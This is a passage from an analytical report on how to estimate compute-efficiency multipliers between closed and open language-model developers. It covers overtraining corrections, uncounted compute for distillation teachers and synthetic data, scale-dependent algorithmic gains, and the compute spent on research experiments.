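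Predicting test results took more compute, and the accuracy varied more. With an additional 1.4-billion-parameter run in the fit, the predicted average error rate over 17 tasks was within 0.05% of the true value for the 6.9-billion-parameter model and within 3.6% for the overtrained one. Predictions for single tasks were much worse. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, they were off by 26% to 82% for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, depending on the training data. A correction for overtraining may therefore be accurate for an average of many tests but inaccurate for a single test.

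Under the refitted formula, even a 0.7% error in loss at 10²⁴ FLOP corresponds to a factor of about 1.7 in compute. The difference in loss between 20 and 400 tokens per parameter is only 1.1% (own calculations).

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the 2022 formula makes larger errors than this. The formula adds one term for size and another for data, so the benefit of more data is the same for a small model as for a large one. In two grids of 404 and 134 training runs, the researchers at Meta found that it wasn't. Increasing both together lowered the loss by more than the separate terms predict. They raised the sum of the two terms to a power k, which restores this interaction:

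L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1 this is the 2022 formula, but the fitted values of k were between 0.31 and 0.45. The researchers fitted both versions to low-compute runs from the larger grid and predicted the results of the runs that used the most compute. For overtrained models, with 56 to 158 tokens per parameter, the average error was 1.94% with the old formula and 0.42% with the new one. On the original Chinchilla data, the interaction was much weaker and the two formulas did about equally well.

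With the new coefficients from either grid, the penalty at 10²⁴ FLOP for using 400 tokens per parameter instead of 20 falls from 2.2 to about 1.4. But Videau and colleagues report their exponents to only two decimal places, and for the larger grid, that rounding alone could put the penalty anywhere from 1.0 to 1.9 (own calculations). Both estimates are also long extrapolations, since no run in either grid came close to 10²⁴ FLOP.

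*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows why the penalty is so hard to estimate. When a formula is fitted to runs that all have the same ratio, parameters and tokens always rise together, so very different coefficients fit equally well but give different predictions for any other ratio. Of the 24 published experimental designs the paper checked, 13 failed its test for a wide enough spread of ratios. In its own experiments with models of 5 to 77 million parameters, designs that varied size and data more independently predicted new runs better in 97.3% of comparisons. Hoffmann and colleagues' design passed the test, but its highest ratio was 341, so the penalty of 5.5 for Llama 3 8B is little more than a guess.

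The optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter isn't fixed either. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found a best ratio of about 10 to 12 on newer datasets with every data selection method its researchers used. If a developer's best ratio is 10, a model trained on 400 tokens per parameter is further from the optimum than the calculation above assumes.

The optimum can also shift toward smaller models trained on more data if the budget includes the compute used to answer questions. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave each model a fixed amount of compute for repeated attempts at a question and counted a success if any attempt was right. A smaller model can make more attempts with the same compute. Their formulas, fitted to 106 models with fewer than a billion parameters, put the optimum far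 above 20 tokens per parameter, and the overtrained models they then built beat the conventional ones. The advantage remained after fine-tuning, although overtrained models were harder to fine-tune. But the tasks were simple, and many users have no way to tell which of several attempts is correct.

### Which way overtraining biases the multiplier

Let p be a model's compute penalty, and let M′ be the multiplier an analyst calculates from scores and 6ND. The multiplier for the recipes alone is then

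M = M′ × p(closed) / p(open)

If only the open model is overtrained, M′ exaggerates the closed developer's advantage. In the invented example, the multiplier was 3.6. If the open model had 400 training tokens per parameter and the closed one had 20, the true multiplier would be 1.6. If those ratios were swapped, it would be 8.0. The correction cancels if both models are overtrained to the same degree. These results are my own calculations with the refitted formula.

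DeepSeek-V3's recipe came out about 17 times as efficient as Llama 3.1 405B's before any adjustment for overtraining. The advantage rises to about 36 times if the full overtraining penalty applies to DeepSeek-V3's 400 tokens per active parameter, but stays close to 17 if the penalty should be based on total parameters (own calculation).

Overtraining also affects the slope used to convert scores into compute, because developers often train every model in a family on the same number of tokens. Meta trained both Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion. The 70B model used ten times the compute and was also much closer to the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, so the predicted fall in loss is as large as an 18-fold increase in compute would produce at a fixed ratio. A slope measured across this family is therefore about 1.26 times too steep for a developer who increases parameters and tokens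 together. Correcting it would raise the multiplier in the invented example from 3.6 to 5.0 (own calculations). Ho and colleagues estimated their return to compute from three Meta families, including this one, so the 9.2 ECI points per tenfold increase used for the matched pairs may be somewhat high.

### Minitron 4B and its parent

Nvidia's Minitron 4B shows how much 6ND can leave out. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) describe making it from Nemotron-4 15B, a model Nvidia had already trained. They ran 1,024 sample texts through the larger model and removed the internal components that responded least strongly, a step called pruning. Then they retrained what was left by distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. They cut the model from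 15 billion parameters to 8 billion, and then to 4 billion.

Mertens and colleagues list Minitron 4B at 10^21.4 FLOP, which matches 6ND for its 4.19 billion parameters and 94 billion retraining tokens. The fuller account looks like this (own calculations from Nvidia's figures, with two operations per teacher parameter and token):

| Computation | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the 4B model | 6 × 4.19 billion × 94 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ |
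| The teacher's predictions for it | 2 × 15.6 billion × 94 billion | 2.9 × 10²¹ |
| Retraining the 8B model | 6 × 8.27 billion × 94 billion | 4.7 × 10²¹ |
| The teacher's predictions for it | 2 × 15.6 billion × 94 billion | 2.9 × 10²¹ |
| Pretraining Nemotron-4 15B | 6 × 15.6 billion × 8 trillion | 7.5 × 10²³ |
| Total | | 7.6 × 10²³ |

The total is about 320 times the listed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the parent model. Parmar and colleagues report the number of H100s, the days and the utilisation for each stage of Nemotron-4 15B's pretraining, and these hardware figures also give 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP (own calculation).

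The compute that major developers needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold between Google's Flan-UL2, at 10^23.1 FLOP, and Minitron 4B, but the size of that fall depends on this figure. If its parent's compute is included, Minitron took about six times as much compute as Flan-UL2 (own calculation). Another model would then hold the record for the lowest compute, and the fall would be smaller. Leaving out the parent's compute probably also contributes to Nvidia's very high developer effect.

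Nvidia's experiment shows how much the small model gained from its larger parent. At what Muralidharan and colleagues count as equal compute, a 4-billion-parameter model trained from scratch scored 24.4% on the knowledge test MMLU, about the same as guessing. A model pruned from the 15-billion-parameter parent and retrained by distillation scored 37.8%, and one pruned from the 8-billion-parameter version scored 42.5%. Pruning followed by ordinary training scored only 24.6%, so the gain depended on the teacher's predictions.

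The comparison slightly favored distillation. The model trained from scratch got 150 billion tokens, against 100 billion for distillation, but it would have got about 224 billion if the teacher's operations had been counted in full (own calculation). This hardly changes the conclusion, since a run from scratch on 400 billion tokens still scored only 26.2%.

How much of the parent's compute to count toward Minitron depends on the question. A developer starting from nothing would have to train a parent first, so the full 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP is the fair figure for measuring how efficiently a recipe turns compute into capability. But Nvidia uses Nemotron-4 15B as a model in its own right, and adding its full pretraining compute to every descendant's total would count the same operations several times. For a company that already has a suitable parent, the additional compute is only about 1.3 × 10²²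 FLOP, including the 8-billion-parameter step (own calculation).

Several models have this problem. *Minitron-SSM* (2025) describes how Nvidia compressed an 8-billion-parameter model into Nemotron-H 4B, and *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) applies the approach to a Polish model. Nvidia has also made a Minitron model from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and it gets credit for that model's efficiency even though Meta paid for most of the computation.

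### Teachers, synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Using a teacher adds compute even when the student is trained from scratch. If the teacher has T active parameters, distillation takes about 6ND + 2TD operations, so 6ND leaves out an amount equal to T/(3N) of the student's own training compute. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* that the best teacher was about 2.5 times the size of the student. At that size, the omitted amount is 83% (own calculation). They also compared their distilled model with one pruned by a method that used no teacher, and trained the pruned model on twice as many tokens to make the compute comparable.

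Developers can also have a stronger model write training text. Generating S tokens with a model that has T active parameters takes about 2TS FLOP, plus the compute used to generate text that the developer later discards. A model with 100 billion active parameters would use 2 × 10²³ FLOP to write a trillion tokens, and training a 10-billion-parameter model on them would take another 6 × 10²² (own calculation with invented sizes). The 6ND estimate for the smaller model would then cover less than a quarter of the total, even before adding a share of the larger model's own training.

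When the stronger model is closed, customers pay fees for the text it generates, and their compute figures don't include the operations used to generate it. Through the text, they also benefit from part of the closed developer's investment in training.

In reinforcement learning, generating a token takes two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes another six. If DeepSeek-V3's developer had generated a trillion tokens and trained on each once, this would have used about 9% as much compute as pretraining (our calculation, using an invented token count). The share would be larger if the developer generated more text or trained on it repeatedly.

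Let u be a model's true compute divided by its counted compute. The corrected multiplier is

M = M′ × u(open) / u(closed)

Leaving out the compute used for an open model's teacher or synthetic data makes the closed developer's advantage look smaller than it is, while overtraining the open model makes it look larger. Suppose the open model in the invented example had 400 tokens per parameter and a teacher 2.5 times its size. Correcting for overtraining divides the multiplier of 3.6 by 2.2, and counting the teacher's compute multiplies it by 1.83, which leaves about 2.9 (own calculation).

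Closed developers have uncounted compute as well. A company that distils a small commercial model from a large unreleased one will look more efficient than it is to outsiders who count only the small model's training. Comparisons can also mix two ways of counting. Anthropic includes post-training when it states that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, whereas a 6ND figure for an open model usually covers only pretraining. If reinforcement learning doubled the open model's total, comparing the two figures directly would understate Anthropic's multiplier by a factor of two.

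## Whether knowledge and compute are interchangeable

Even with accurate compute figures and a correction for overtraining, a multiplier rests on the assumption that a better recipe is worth the same factor of compute at every scale. That may be false, and a developer may also know things that no amount of compute would replace.

### Pricing improvements in compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, wanted to compare techniques that researchers had measured on different tests. Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a knowledge quiz may be very different amounts of progress. They therefore converted each improvement into training compute and called the result the compute-equivalent gain:

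1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the improvement.
2. Measure the score at the same C with the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The multiplier for closed and open models uses the same calculation, with a closed recipe in place of the improvement. Davidson and colleagues applied this calculation to techniques added after pretraining, such as web browsing, better prompts and fine-tuning. Most gains were more than fivefold, and many were more than 20-fold. The fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute.

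The gains varied widely between tests. Davidson and colleagues estimated that Minerva, a model fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific papers, had a gain of 5 on school mathematics problems and 1,700 on the harder MATH benchmark. Having the model answer each problem repeatedly and choosing the most common answer raised the MATH gain to 1.2 million. They thought some of these numbers implausible, and warned that a high gain can simply mean that extra compute does little on that test.

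In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to the whole field. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which each year of progress has the same effect as multiplying a model's parameters and training data by constant factors. Multiplying the adjusted parameters and data together gives "effective compute". They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The conference version of the paper gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months.

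Extended from 2014 to 2023, that rate implies a 22,000-fold gain. The researchers were wary of this figure because they saw no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data and expected some recent methods to help little at small scales. They also tried formulas in which the scaling exponents change over time, and these fitted almost as well. The constant factor therefore came largely from the choice of formula, and the data could neither confirm it nor rule it out.

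### When the slopes differ

If knowledge really is worth a constant factor, the closed recipe's line is the open recipe's line moved sideways. To see what happens otherwise, give the open recipe height a and slope b, and the closed recipe height a′ and slope b′. The open developer matches a closed model trained with compute C when

a + b log₁₀(M × C) = a′ + b′ log₁₀(C)

Solving for the multiplier gives

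log₁₀(M) = (a′ − a)/b + (b′/b − 1) × log₁₀(C)

If the slopes are equal, the last term vanishes and M is constant. Otherwise, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies M by 10^(b′/b − 1).

Suppose the closed model scores 70% and the open model 60% at 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the invented example, but the closed recipe has a slope of 0.9 and the open one 0.8 (own calculations):

| | At 10²⁴ FLOP | At 10²⁶ FLOP |
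|---|---|---|
| Open model's score | 60% | 88% |
| Closed model's score | 70% | 93% |
| Residual in log-odds | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Extra compute the open recipe needs to match the closed model | 3.6× | 6.3× |
| Compute the closed recipe saves in matching the open model | 3.1× | 5.2× |

The multiplier rises from 3.6 to 6.3 although neither developer has learned anything new. The last two rows also differ, because one is measured along the open line and the other along the closed line. Davidson and colleagues note that both definitions are legitimate but agree only if the gain is the same at every scale.

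The two lines cross at about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and below that the closed recipe does worse than the open one (own calculation). A developer who tested the closed recipe only in tiny runs would therefore reject it.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether this happens in practice. They first ran ablations, experiments that remove one improvement at a time, on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The transformer is the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Most of the improvements were small:

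- Changing the learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.
- A newer activation function (SwiGLU) gave a gain of 1.17.
- Rotary encoding of word order gave 1.44 over the original method.
- The AdamW optimiser gave 1.67 over plain gradient descent.
- Normalising the input of each layer instead of its output gave 1.87.

The gains also overlapped. Based on their separate effects, four changes made to transformers since 2017 should have given a combined factor of 3.55, but the measured factor was 1.33. For all changes since the LSTM, the architecture that transformers replaced, the predicted factor was 21.7 and the measured factor was 7.9. Multiplying the published gains from a closed developer's known techniques would therefore probably overstate the developer's advantage.

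The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach a loss that small models can reach, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss. Extrapolating to typical training runs of 2017 gives a gap of about 77-fold. The reducible part of the loss fell as C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and C^(−0.093) for the transformer, so the gap grows about 3.6-fold for each hundredfold increase in compute (own calculation). Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper had estimated the transformer's gain at 6.6-fold at 10²² FLOP and 7.2-fold at 10²⁵, but its formula gave both kinds of model the same exponents, so it could hardly have found a gain that grew with scale.

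A second gain came from dividing compute differently between parameters and data. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following the 2020 advice of Kaplan and colleagues instead of the 2022 advice of Hoffmann and colleagues. They used the rounded coefficients printed in the 2022 paper. Repeating the calculation with the coefficients that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted gives smaller gains that still grow (own calculations, except the 3.7):

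| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain with the printed coefficients | Gain with the refitted coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 | 7.8 |
| 10²⁶ | 130 | 39 |

Gundlach and colleagues estimate gains at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. They attribute a factor of 352 to the change of architecture, 3.7 to the new balance of parameters and data, and 2.6 to improvements that don't depend on scale, for a combined factor of about 3,360. These are long extrapolations, because the largest experiments used only around 10¹⁷ FLOP (own estimate). Changing the difference between the two exponents by up to 25% gives combined factors from 485 to 35,860. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have scaled better.

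Closed and open developers both use transformers, and both have known since 2022 how to balance parameters and data. The comparison between a modern transformer and a 2017-style one, whose exponents were 0.093 and 0.089, is therefore more relevant. With that difference, a hundredfold increase in compute changes the multiplier by only about 20% (own calculation). The multiplier between a closed and an open model would grow much faster only if the closed developer had a secret innovation comparable to the transformer.

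Measured efficiency gains also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. The series becomes 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at a factor of 2. Similarly, a closed developer's multiplier over Llama 2 could keep rising while its multiplier over the best current open recipe stayed the same.

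### Other model families and datasets

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) collected losses for 485 pretrained models in more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws. All five parameters of the usual formula often differed greatly between families, including the exponents that determine how quickly loss falls as model size and data increase. Taken at face value, these differences would rule out a constant multiplier.

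Quite different parameters can give similar predictions, so different fitted exponents are weak evidence that two recipes scale differently. When the researchers took the two parameters for model size from another study and fitted only the rest, they predicted the loss of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model from a 1-billion-parameter one with an error below 1%. For OPT, the errors were 15% to 37%. Even a 1% error in loss corresponds to a factor of about 2 in compute at 10²⁴ FLOP (own calculation with the refitted formula), so an accurate forecast of loss can still give a poor estimate of a compute multiplier.

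*open-sci-ref-0.02* (Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues, 2026) compares nine datasets by training transformers with 0.13 to 1.7 billion parameters on each, using the same architecture, tokenizer and training procedure. Most datasets kept roughly the same rank at every size. The exception was MixtureVitae, a collection of mostly permissively licensed text with a lot of mathematics, code and instructions. It ranked near the bottom at 0.13 billion parameters but had nearly caught up with FineWeb-Edu, a popular set of educational web pages, at 1.7 billion. Because the relative value of these two datasets changes so much with scale, no constant multiplier can describe it.

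The runs also show how much the choice of data alone can matter. After a trillion tokens each, the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on Nemotron-CC-HQ averaged 67% across 11 tests, and the one trained on FineWeb-Edu averaged 60%. At the rate the FineWeb-Edu model improved between 300 billion and a trillion tokens, it would need about 15 times as much compute to close the gap. Correcting for overtraining lowers that factor to about 4 (own calculations from rounded scores).

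The same correction shrinks the compute advantage in the paper's best-known comparison. The Nemotron-CC-HQ model matched SmolLM2-1.7B, another open model, with about one-eleventh of the compute. SmolLM2 has the same number of parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens, or about 6,500 per parameter. By the refitted formula, that extra training improves the model only as much as about 2.2 times the compute would at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters (own calculation, and a long extrapolation). Nezhurina and colleagues say that this was not a controlled comparison.

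They also show that EuroLLM-1.7B scored lower than their own model trained on 300 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, despite using 13 times the compute. A line from such a weak small model to a larger one in the same family looks steep, which misleadingly suggests that the recipe scales unusually well.

### The shrinking cost of diffusion models

A dispute over diffusion language models shows how much a multiplier can change under better controls. Ordinary language models are autoregressive, so they produce text one token at a time from left to right. Diffusion models start from masked text and fill in several tokens at once, which can make them much faster to run. A 2025 study found that diffusion models needed 16 times as much training compute as autoregressive models to reach the same loss, and the figure became widely known.

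Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, repeated the comparison with about 1,700 trained models. Using the original way of scoring, they got a similar number, 17.8. They then changed the comparison step by step:

| Change | Multiplier at 10²⁰ FLOP |
|---|---|
| Original scoring and design | 17.8 |
| Exact scoring of the same trained models | 12.8 |
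| Generating text in blocks of 32 tokens | 9.6 |
| Separate parts for reading finished text and filling in new text | 7.8 |
| Blocks of 8 tokens | 4.6 |
| Blocks of 4 tokens | 3.0 |

The first change, which required no new training, was to score the diffusion model in the order it fills in text in practice, starting with the tokens it is most confident about. The old method calculated an upper limit on the model's loss, averaged over random orders. The change removed more than a quarter of the multiplier, and that part had been an artefact of measurement.

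The later steps changed the recipe. Smaller blocks make a diffusion model more like an autoregressive one, so part of the improvement comes from giving up some of what made diffusion attractive. The original figure of 16 fairly described one old design under one scoring rule, but people had come to treat it as a property of diffusion models in general.

Wang and colleagues calculated the multiplier by taking the diffusion model's loss at 10²⁰ FLOP and finding the smaller amount of compute at which the autoregressive model reached it, which lay within the range they had tested. Starting from the autoregressive model's loss at 10²⁰ FLOP and finding the compute the diffusion model would need to match it would have required extrapolation. For the exactly scored original design, their fitted lines give a multiplier of 10.8 by this second method, compared with 12.8 by the first. If those lines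 held as far as 10²⁶ FLOP, the 12.8 would shrink to about 5 (own calculations), but Wang and colleagues regard the exponents as valid only near the scales they tested.

### What more compute does not buy

Some improvements can't be matched by any amount of training compute. A language model without web access can't look up this morning's news, however long its developer pretrains it. Davidson and colleagues left out several techniques because no model could do the relevant task without them.

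Post-training is harder to convert into an equivalent amount of compute, because the result depends heavily on the test. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, matched a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute when people chose between answers, but it brought no gain on many ordinary language tests. OpenAI's reasoning models also outscored GPT-4.5, even though they were built on older base models with a higher loss. This suggests that achieving the same improvement through more pretraining would have taken a very large amount of compute.

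Data can work in the same way. On CommonsenseQA, a five-option test on which guessing gives 20%, the FineWeb-Edu model scored 21% after 300 billion tokens and 23% after a trillion. The Nemotron-CC-HQ model scored 60% with the same compute as the trillion-token run. Nezhurina and colleagues connect such gaps to the instruction-like text in some of the datasets. A much larger FineWeb-Edu model would probably learn the task eventually, but these runs don't show a clear enough trend to calculate how large it would need to be. A company's private legal or medical records may contain facts that appear nowhere in a rival's data, and a larger model trained on the rival's data would still lack them.

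The usual formula hides this problem because a straight line in log-odds eventually reaches any score below 100%. Suppose instead that the open recipe's error rate on some test is

0.20 + 0.30 × (C / 10²⁴)^(−0.15)

so it can never answer more than 80% of the questions. At 10²⁴ FLOP it answers half. To reach 60% it needs 15 times the compute, and to reach 70% about 1,500 times. It never gets to 80%. An analyst who assumed a straight line with a slope of 0.8 would report a multiplier of 54 for a closed model that scores 80% (own calculations with invented numbers).

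Other knowledge is valuable without changing the multiplier. Gundlach and colleagues mention FlashAttention, which speeds up training without reducing the number of operations. A developer that uses its chips 1.5 times as efficiently can do 1.5 times as much training on them, which appears in the comparison as extra compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, attribute much of the efficiency gain from 2019 to 2024 to better data, but argue that saving compute may not have been the main value of better model designs.

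### The case for a local multiplier

The multiplier is still useful for summarizing how two recipes compare near one level of compute. In the example with slopes of 0.8 and 0.9, a tenfold change in compute moves it from 3.6 to 4.8 (own calculation), which is small compared with the threefold or tenfold uncertainty in most compute figures for closed models. Unequal slopes are therefore unlikely to be the largest problem when comparing two frontier transformers of similar size.

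Predicted differences between recipes can also be more reliable than the fitted curves used to calculate them. Wang and colleagues trained a few models with three times their largest earlier budget. Every loss was about 1.1% higher than predicted, but this shared error mostly cancelled in comparisons between models. The gap between the autoregressive model and one of the diffusion designs was 0.262, close to the predicted 0.257.

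Davidson and colleagues defend the measure on similar grounds. They consider individual estimates noisy but useful in aggregate, and they think experiments can identify the worst cases, where more compute barely improves the score.

Even a local multiplier needs to be stated with its conditions, including the baseline recipe, the test and the amount of compute at which the analyst estimated it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing common assumptions could change some estimates of yearly progress by close to a factor of ten. Estimates can also agree by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that, of three estimates of about three- or fourfold a year, two concern the cost of training and the third concerns the cost of running models.

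### Compute spent on finding the recipe

Developers also use compute to gain knowledge. Researchers find better recipes largely by training many models and comparing them, and the compute figure for the final model doesn't include those experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that more than 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to something other than the final training runs of released models.

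In an invented example, a closed and an open developer each use 10²⁵ FLOP for a final run, and the closed recipe has a multiplier of 3.6. The closed developer also uses 10²⁶ FLOP for experiments, and the open one 10²⁵. To match the closed model, the open developer would have to increase its final run to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for a total of 4.6 × 10²⁵. The closed developer's total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, more than twice as much (own calculation), even though its recipe is more efficient in the final run. The balance shifts toward the closed developer if it uses the same recipe for several models, since it runs the experiments only once.

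Large-scale experiments matter most for the kind of improvement that Gundlach and colleagues studied, which helps more at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) classifies many past pretraining improvements as this kind. A company that can afford only small tests may overlook such improvements, and it gains less from them even if someone else publishes them.

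Epoch AI considers three ways that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up: discovering better methods faster, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps these developers more than it helps the leaders.

Epoch AI doubts that poorer companies discover methods faster. Scarcity does push them to save compute and take risks that a company with a huge training run would avoid, but leading companies can run more experiments and pay staff more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for local prices. Transformers, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

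Copying a method takes fewer resources than discovering it and can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies followed OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. However, a new training run can take another three months, and the leaders can copy in return, especially from open models. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on final runs, so copying hasn't replaced their own research.

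Epoch AI finds the third route, training on a leader's outputs, the most promising. About 4 billion tokens of output are enough to pass on much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to another model, and MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion from Claude. Smaller models end up with less of that ability. On AIME, a mathematics competition, a model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses that this route reduces the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

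On this account, part of a closed laboratory's residual comes from the compute it used for earlier research. An open developer that copies methods or trains on Claude's answers gets some of the same benefit without running the experiments, which makes the measured gap smaller. But the amount of research compute can't be the whole explanation. In the matched pairs from 2024, DeepSeek's recipe was well ahead of GPT-4o's, although OpenAI had far more compute for experiments.
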